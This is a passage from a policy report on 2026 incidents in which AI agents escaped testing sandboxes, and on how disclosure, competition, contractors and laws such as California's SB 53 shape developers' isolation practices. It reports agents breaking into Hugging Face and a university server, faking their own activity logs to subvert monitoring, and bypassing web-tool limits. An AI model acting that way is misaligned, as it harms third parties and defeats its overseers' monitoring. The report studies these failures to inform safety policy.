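Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, and the two can extend it by mutual consent. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. These terms address several objections to OpenAI's review. Anthropic had already offered access to all the transcripts on 30 July, before METR and Redwood had reported on OpenAI, so criticism of that review may not be the reason for them. Krueger's objection still applies, because METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

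Anthropic also changed how it tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. This change addresses the fault that caused the incidents, so Anthropic would have had good reason to make it even if the incidents had stayed private. It is therefore poor evidence that publicity had an effect.

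### Scoring what developers publish

A few researchers measure disclosure across the industry. The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and elsewhere. A developer earns a point for each of the index's 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point on the main sources of the usage data in its training, because the company provided no information.

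In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. The fall may be partly due to the researchers changing some indicators and adding new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The leading American developers were mostly in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies avoid very low scores because these would damage their reputations, but have little incentive to lead in transparency.

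The index covers risk evaluations but has no indicator for how a developer isolated its tests. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues is slightly more relevant. It used public evidence to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score zero, so the score measures disclosure more than security. It also concerns the theft of weights rather than the containment of models during tests.

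The *2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined the public documentation of 30 agent products. The developers of 25 products had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. The index covers sandboxing only as a feature of the product customers use.

All three measures predate July 2026, so they can't show whether that summer's publicity led to more disclosure. They also give a developer almost no reason to isolate its tests well. Anthropic's score would have been the same whether or not Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. An index could correct this by recording, for each dangerous test, whether the sandbox had outbound access, who checked, and when.

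### Voters, investors and customers

Attention is more likely to change a developer's behaviour if somebody with power over the company acts on it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But people can support such rules in a survey without changing how they vote or which chatbot they use. A survey about rules also doesn't measure what people think of isolated testing, which few of them would have heard of in 2025.

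To find out whether investors care, economists usually do an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved on a given day from the movement of the whole market, and attribute the rest to the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

In 2006, Alessandro Acquisti, Allan Friedman and Rahul Telang found that a company's shares fell by about 0.6 per cent when news of a data breach came out, but that the effect soon faded. A $200 billion company would lose about $1.2 billion on paper, perhaps for only a few days. Executives who expect the price to recover may not spend much to prevent the drop.

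An event study could not measure OpenAI's loss in July, because its shares did not trade publicly. Google and Meta are so large that ordinary daily changes in their share prices would probably hide the effect of a testing incident.

Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price on the day Axios reported that AI staff considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions both events without claiming that one caused the other. The shares fell in premarket trading, possibly before many investors had read the report. The IBTimes UK story also quotes a congressman who mentioned important news about Nvidia from the previous day, which might have moved AI shares too.

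Customers could have a more direct influence. A law firm's article on the legal news site Mondaq advises businesses to ask AI vendors how they limit network access during evaluations. If a few large customers refused to buy without a good answer, isolation would start to bring in revenue. But a law firm recommending the question doesn't mean customers will lose interest in a product because of the answer. Even Hugging Face responded mildly to the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI included in its post.

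### Blame and silence

Anthropic said its review followed a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, investigators look for the causes of a failure without trying to punish anyone, because people who expect punishment tend to hide their mistakes. Companies may do the same. Within about five weeks of its first post, OpenAI had received the attorneys general's letter, questions from Congress and a subpoena. Anyone who wants to sue can now cite its admission that early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

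Google's silence looks more sensible from this point of view. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed security lapse, a reputation worth keeping. By September, the developers that published first had already taken most of the criticism, and Google could disclose an error that was already familiar. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner, much as in the earlier cases.

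The criticism of OpenAI did not stop Anthropic or Meta from publishing within about two weeks. Blame may discourage disclosure in general, but these cases don't show a strong effect.

The possibility that developers get too much credit for reporting on themselves is at least as worrying. The Mondaq article called Anthropic's announcement the second "lab-initiated disclosure" in two weeks, although OpenAI's had come five days after its victim's. It also criticised OpenAI for not involving an independent evaluator, although OpenAI had named METR and Redwood on 29 July. It described as "genuinely good news" that Anthropic's newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real, but in Anthropic's later reruns that model usually continued.

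The lawyers had little information beyond what the companies had told them. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Even developers who give outsiders confidential access can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

It seems sensible to credit a developer for warning victims promptly and publishing soon afterwards, since victims can confirm the dates. The developer's explanation of why the model misbehaved deserves much less credit until someone independent has examined the transcripts. Blame is most useful when it is for concealment, because a developer that expects harsher treatment for hiding an incident than for reporting it has a reason to report it, provided it thinks somebody might find out.

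### Incidents nobody disclosed

For four of the table's eight entries, the public first heard from someone other than the developer, or the developer spoke only after a reporter asked. Outsiders found these cases partly because they were unusually visible. Hugging Face had a capable security team, and the wiki's pages were open to everyone. A break-in at a small company with no security staff would probably leave nothing for a journalist to find, even if it did more harm.

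The public record can't show how many incidents developers have kept to themselves or how many they have missed. It also can't show whether publicity makes isolation failures rarer. A rise in published cases might mean that isolation has worsened, that developers are searching better, or that they are being more honest about what they find.

An independent second search would help with the missed cases. Suppose a developer searches its logs and finds eight incidents, and an auditor who searches the same logs without seeing the developer's list finds ten, six of which are also on that list. Biologists use a simple formula for estimating an animal population from two such counts:

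estimated total = 8 × 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 13

The two searches together found 12 different incidents, so they probably missed about one. The estimate assumes that an incident the developer missed is no harder than any other for the auditor to find. If both use similar AI models to read the transcripts, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true number will be higher.

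## The industry record: how competition affects testing

A developer can cut a test short much more easily than it can speed up training, so if competition weakens testing, testers should get less time with a new model before its release.

### From months to days

The testers who told Axios in July 2026 that they get days with a model instead of weeks were repeating an old complaint. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting less than a week with OpenAI's next model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

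These reports rely mostly on unnamed people who want more time, and none includes an industry-wide count of tests or days spent testing. But OpenAI did not deny the change in 2025. It said automated tests had made its evaluations quicker, which is surely true of some evaluations.

More frequent releases also shorten the time testers have with each model. Suppose a developer releases one model a year and gives testers 26 weeks with it. If it switches to six models a year and gives testers two weeks with each, they get 12 weeks in total and have to start again with every model. Competition presumably explains much of the faster pace, but the technology has also improved faster, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

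More testing time would not always help. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", because many models now score highly on the routine hacking tests. Another month with tests that models already pass would reveal very little. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a misaligned model can do harm long before its release. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, because it happened during an internal test and a longer period for outside testing before release would not have prevented it. But earlier testing needs better isolation because, as OpenAI points out, models in development may not have finished their safety training.

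### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Several developers have published policies on when they would stop work on a dangerous model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them. Combining its lists shows which policies had conditions for halting development, halting deployment, or both.

| Conditions for halting | Developers |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
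| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Neither | Cohere |

Conditions for halting development matter more for isolated testing than conditions for halting deployment, because most isolated testing happens before deployment. Four of the 12 policies had no conditions for halting development. METR's nine common elements include protecting model weights and limiting misuse after release, but not isolating tests.

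Some policies also let a developer relax its safeguards when rivals lack comparable ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. A footnote in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but that it would then press the US government to regulate.

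The argument for these clauses is that one more unprotected model adds little risk when criminals can already use a rival's. This is reasonable for misuse of released models, but it doesn't work for isolation. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a break-in during testing. The chance of at least one break-in is 9.75 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent if one developer isolates its tests perfectly. That developer removes almost as much risk as it would if its rival's tests were also perfectly isolated.

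Anthropic changed its policy on pausing in February 2026, when version 3.0 took effect. Under earlier versions, it had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The rule changed roughly as follows:

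Before: pause if safeguards are inadequate.

After: pause if safeguards are inadequate and Anthropic has a significant lead.

The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. One safety argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the condition for stopping will seldom be met. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile and not very reliable account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A test that reveals a serious danger is no longer enough to decide whether Anthropic has to stop, because the company must also consider its rivals' progress.

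Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI, too, began rewriting its framework after the attack and after finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The version that METR examined requires safeguards for a model with critical abilities even during development, and these would presumably cover its test environment. If OpenAI keeps its clause about rivals, the clause could therefore affect isolation as well as release.

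### Two developers go offline

Despite competition, two leading developers announced restrictions in October 2026 that make their own work harder. Anthropic said on 9 October that it had restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations, and OpenAI said on 23 October that it would train its frontier models offline.

OpenAI was probably not copying Anthropic. According to Engadget, it had restarted training on 1 October, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, and it must have prepared the offline environment before that. Each company also had recent failures of its own to address. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview got an error while using a university's scientific tool, found a flaw in the tool, and ran commands on the university's server. Other Claude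 models got around the limits on their web tools or retrieved information that normally costs money.

Anthropic's restriction applies to internal evaluations, while OpenAI's applies to frontier training and most evaluation. Both are temporary, but neither company has set a measurable condition for lifting its restriction. Anthropic says only that it must first establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable.

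Anthropic also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. This puts it at a small competitive disadvantage, because customers compare models by their public test scores, and a score from an offline version may not be comparable with a rival's.

It is unclear whether Google, Meta and xAI have made similar changes, since a developer can restrict its sandboxes without announcing it. Google did not slow its releases. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore risked falling behind by holding back, though Google's frequent releases don't show that it tests carelessly.

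### Holding back while rivals go on

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September. It says that this put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it acted without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

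Anthropic's February policy would not clearly have required this delay, because the company's lead was small. The text of a safety policy is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will do, at least when the developer does more than the policy requires.

The delay is also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. Much of the work during the delay concerns the model's alignment and the theft of its weights, so the delay is only indirect evidence about isolated testing. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay.

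#### Three motives for the same decision

A developer might delay a model because another break-in would drive away customers, because it fears regulation, or because its managers think the model is dangerous. Any of these could have led OpenAI to stop in September. Congress and state attorneys general were already asking questions, and the company was selling to businesses that might worry about a supplier whose agents attack third parties. Its managers may also have been alarmed.

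Anthropic's motives are equally hard to separate. It announced its delay 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, so it had the money to wait. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws that would slow his rivals too. Fear of a catastrophe would explain that proposal, but so would a wish to make competitors match Anthropic's spending on safety.

Future decisions may be more informative. If OpenAI puts its agents back online soon after a rival overtakes it, without describing any improvements to its safeguards, commercial pressure will be the most likely reason. If it keeps them offline while losing customers, its managers' views or the threat of regulation will look more important. Minutes of the meetings where managers decided to delay would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them.

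### Recruits, customers and insurers

Competition can also make developers more careful if people prefer careful developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

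This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and developers compete hard for them. But Amodei gives no figures, and the claim makes his company look good. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to get hired, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters. He also objects that Anthropic's racing to stay in front leads others to race too. Recruits can only reward practices they know about, and few applicants would have asked about outbound access before July.

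Many business customers already ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines the supplier's security controls. The supplier chooses which systems the report covers, usually those that handle customers' data. An AI developer could therefore get a clean report on its products even if a research sandbox had an open internet connection. Customers who care about isolation would have to ask for a report that covers the test environments.

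Insurers could demand the same thing before covering a developer, but some have moved towards not covering AI at all. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI rather than the developers that test it. Still, an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect a developer's sandbox. The idea that customers or insurers will make developers prove they isolate their tests is still mostly a prediction.

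### The economics of a shared contractor

Competition on cost gives developers a reason to hire the same evaluation contractor. Suppose a realistic hacking test costs $4 million to build and $500,000 to run for each developer. If four developers built their own tests, each would pay $4.5 million. If they shared a contractor that built the test once, each would pay $1.5 million plus a share of the contractor's profit. The contractor would also gain experience from testing several companies' models.

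Sharing also spreads the contractor's mistakes. Suppose that any newly built environment has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden internet connection.

| | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 34% | 10% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.01% | 10% |

On these assumptions, sharing does not increase the average number of developers affected. It makes failures rarer, but each one affects more developers. It should also make failures easier to prevent, because one careful check protects everyone.

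It is hard to get someone to make that check. Suppose it costs $100,000 and an open connection would cost each developer $3 million. A developer that expected nobody else to check would gain $300,000 on average by preventing the failure, so it would pay for the check. A developer that expected the contractor or another customer to check would save its money, and if everyone expected someone else to do it, nobody would check.

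The developers that hired Irregular could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page, so the time and money needed to check cannot explain why they missed it. Weak control is a more likely explanation. The contractor had configured the network, the developers had the models and their transcripts, and each side could assume that the other was responsible for isolation.

A better contract would name the person who tests the connection before each run, give both companies the logs, and require the contractor to warn its other customers about any fault. It could also make the contractor pay part, but not all, of the cost of any break-in, so that developers still have a reason to check its work. Meta attributed its incident to the testing company's error, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), but Meta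 had chosen the contractor and supplied the model.

Contractors also depend on a few large buyers, which could make them reluctant to report bad news or insist on a slower test. Pollution auditing provides good evidence of this problem. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors falsely passed factories much less often, and the factories then polluted less.

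AI developers could similarly pay into a fund that assigns contractors to tests and pays for second checks. The fund would need to use several contractors with separately built environments so that their tests don't share the same errors, which would offset part of the saving.

### Proposals for moving together

In September Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would bring in outside evaluators and give them the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of development. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with outside evaluators. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google's Demis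 Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's appeal, and that Altman also planned to bring outside evaluators into OpenAI's development teams.

Evaluators with employee-like access could check a sandbox's isolation before a run instead of reading about it afterwards. They would still need the developer's consent unless a law required their presence.

In November Amodei proposed making several commitments compulsory, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that Anthropic plans to try only 14 days on its own. The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long. Competition is an obvious explanation for the gap, though Anthropic may also want a short trial first.

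Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before a model crosses each agreed capability threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, common standards would keep the more careful developers from falling behind. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the next word about as well as a guess among ten equally likely words.

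Perplexity is a questionable basis for a shared rule. It depends on the text and on how a model divides words into tokens, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between developers. It also doesn't measure improvements from step-by-step reasoning, which can make an agent much better at hacking. Outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

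Joint test standards would be a more modest kind of coordination. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's call for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Claims Journal reports that Irregular is working with others in the security industry on new testing standards. A useful first standard might cover only a few things, such as who checks outbound access and how quickly a contractor must warn its other customers. Compliance would be easy to verify, and no developer would have to reveal how capable its model is.

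Even safety agreements between competitors can create legal problems. InfoCom reports that lawyers have warned that American courts might treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption from competition law, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said none was necessary. An agreement to isolate dangerous tests looks much safer legally than one to delay model releases, because it doesn't limit what anyone sells.

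### Objections from Meta, smaller developers and Washington

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic support his view that a developer can hold back without an agreement. But the public also needs protection from companies that don't delay voluntarily. Amodei answers that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments can put everyone at risk.

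Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, argues that strict safety rules could help the top companies keep their lead by letting them write the standards for everyone else. He has a point, because the fixed costs of isolation are harder for small companies to bear, but a standard that applied only to tests of dangerous capabilities would spare most of them those costs.

The most influential objection in Washington, made by President Trump and his AI adviser, David Sacks, is that a slowdown would let China get ahead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed all their progress by that long, and Chinese developers did not wait, American developers would lose between a sixth and half of that lead. The real loss would be smaller, since a developer could still sell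 the new model during the wait. Amodei wants tighter export controls to make up for the loss.

The need to stay ahead of China is a serious objection to slowing development, but a weak one to isolating tests. Isolation need not delay much other work, and the United States gains no advantage over China when an agent breaks into an American company during a test.

A developer that pays for careful testing may lose customers to a cheaper open-weight model, which anyone can download and whose developer spent much less on testing. OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and closed models. Such standards could work for tests before publication, while the developer still has sole control of the weights. After that, thousands of people can modify the model and test it however they like, and an agreement among developers would not bind them.

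## Laws and enforcement: what developers must test and report

A law can bind a developer that would never join a voluntary agreement. But most current AI laws focus on the release of finished models and on very large disasters. The isolation failures of 2026 happened mostly before release and, as far as anyone knows, injured nobody, so these laws apply to them much less than one might expect.

### Four questions for each law

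The table shows the position in November 2026, including laws that start later.

| Instrument | Must the developer test? | Must it isolate the test? | Must it report an isolation failure? | Must it publish results? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes, including adversarial tests | Not expressly | Only a "serious incident", without undue delay | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
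| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, in more detail | Partly, to protect the weights | Only a serious incident, within 2 to 15 days | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | It must follow its own published plan | No | Only a "critical safety incident", within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Summaries, on release | $1 million per violation |
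| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No | No | None for avoiding an audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | No | Only a critical safety incident, within 72 hours | Summaries, on release | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Its own plan, with yearly audits from 2028 | No | Only a critical safety incident, within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Summaries, and a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million |
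| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | None |

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to run a dangerous test in isolation.

**European Union.** The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

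Developers can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter lists sandboxing as one way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The Code therefore includes isolation to protect the developer's weights rather than other people's computers.

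California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and a large frontier developer as one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the theft of unreleased weights and the dangers of using models inside the company, including a model that gets around its overseers, but it does not have to mention sandboxes.

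If a developer promises in its framework to test dangerous models offline and then doesn't, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million. This gives the promise some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep it vague. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

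The maximum penalty is also small, at about 2 per cent of the $48 million estimated earlier as the cost of delaying a flagship model by a week. A European fine could be far larger, at up to €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover.

California added two laws on auditing in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. No developer has to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

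New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California.

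Illinois went further by requiring outside audits of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for both the audits and the framework they examine. A developer must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and must publish a redacted version within 30 days, according to a summary from the software distributor Carahsoft.

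The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that seeks a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and its rules were still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish them.

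The September accord between Trump and six technology companies covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Any of these could improve isolation, but no one can enforce them in court. The UK has no frontier AI law either, and UK AISI depends on developers' cooperation to test their models before release.

### Would the Hugging Face attack count?

Comparing the July attack with each clause of the legal definitions helps show what the reporting duties cover. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the EU AI Act defines four kinds of serious incident. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

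| Definition | What it requires | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, clause 1 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| SB 53, clause 2 | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The right kind of conduct, but far too little damage |
| SB 53, clause 3 | Loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
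| SB 53, clause 4 | A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| AI Act, (a) | Death or serious harm to health | None known |
| AI Act, (b) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Almost certainly not |
| AI Act, (c) | A breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents took personal data |
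| AI Act, (d) | Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful |
| Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | Probably |

#### California's fourth clause

California officials decided that the attack was not reportable. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The decision is clearly right under the first three clauses, but the fourth is a closer call than Snow suggested because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

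It does require deception aimed at the developer. Mission Local notes that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood's report on the agents' behaviour came out 16 days after the hearing, so Snow may not have had this evidence. But his office has not publicly changed its view. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

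The clause also excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. The public broadcaster KQED describes the exclusion more broadly in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

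That leaves "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law doesn't define further. One could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a real company showed such an increase, or that a break-in with limited damage was far less serious than a billion-dollar disaster. A cautious developer would have filed a report, but one that didn't would have a respectable defence, which the state had already accepted.

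Anthropic's three incidents in the July disclosure probably fall outside even the fourth clause. Claude broke into real organisations, but nothing published about the incidents suggests that it was deceiving Anthropic.

#### The European answer

The best argument for reporting under the AI Act is that the agents took personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. It is unclear whether the data they copied from Hugging Face included personal data about Europeans.

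It is also unclear whether the Act applied at all, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion gives OpenAI a better argument for the unreleased model. However, the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk includes risks that arise from a model's development, and the Code calls for developers to manage risk throughout a model's life. It would be odd if developers had to manage the risk of a break-in during testing but did not have to report one that happened.

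The Code's clause on cyberattacks fits the facts best. If it applies, OpenAI, as a signatory, would have had five days to report the attack after learning that its models were involved. The Commission could not yet fine OpenAI, because its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about two weeks after the attack.

An event in internal testing can therefore count as an incident in both places, and California's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. But most of what happened in 2026 fell outside the definitions.

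#### Deadlines and secrecy

Had the attack counted everywhere, with OpenAI's discovery dated 20 July, the deadlines would have been:

New York and Illinois, if in force: 23 July

EU Code of Practice: 25 July

California: 4 August

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. A shorter deadline would have made no difference unless it started from one of the earlier warning signs, such as the alarm on 27 June. It would be hard to write that starting point into law, because the staff who saw the signs did not recognise them as an incident.

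A report to the state would also have stayed secret. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2027. The law doesn't require developers to tell the victim. KQED points out that California does require companies to disclose when they have been hacked, so a victim may have to disclose an attack while the company whose agent carried it out says nothing.

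### How near misses dropped out

Earlier bills would have covered more. San Francisco Public Press reports that New York's original bill covered cases where a model acted without a user's request or escaped, and a spokesperson for its sponsor said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

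An earlier draft of SB 53 also required outside audits starting in 2030. Amendments removed this requirement and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor had worried about giving the public a false sense of security, and nobody had yet seen an AI agent break into a third party's servers during a test.

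*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the general approach of SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed. The law is meant to reduce this problem by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions, and the government checks their claims. The report accepts that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That is a large qualification, because if the first publicly known attack of this kind doesn't lead to a report, the law isn't yet producing the evidence it was meant to.

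Newsom's office answers that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the yearly review in the law covers only which models and developers the law applies to. The legislature would have to take up the definition of an incident separately.

OpenAI asked for roughly that change in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, and to have developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would not cover the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no third party, or thousands of edits to a wiki that anyone may edit. A developer would still not have to report that its agents had spent weeks defeating its sandbox if they had not yet threatened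 another organisation's confidential information.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, when there was little time to pass legislation. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote that companies can't complain about a race while "fighting commonsense guardrails".

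### Questions asked and penalties imposed

Officials have responded almost entirely by seeking information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September. Other members of Congress asked OpenAI for records and, according to Mission Local, received little. Australia has held a hearing. The European Commission has sent information requests, and it can now fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers.

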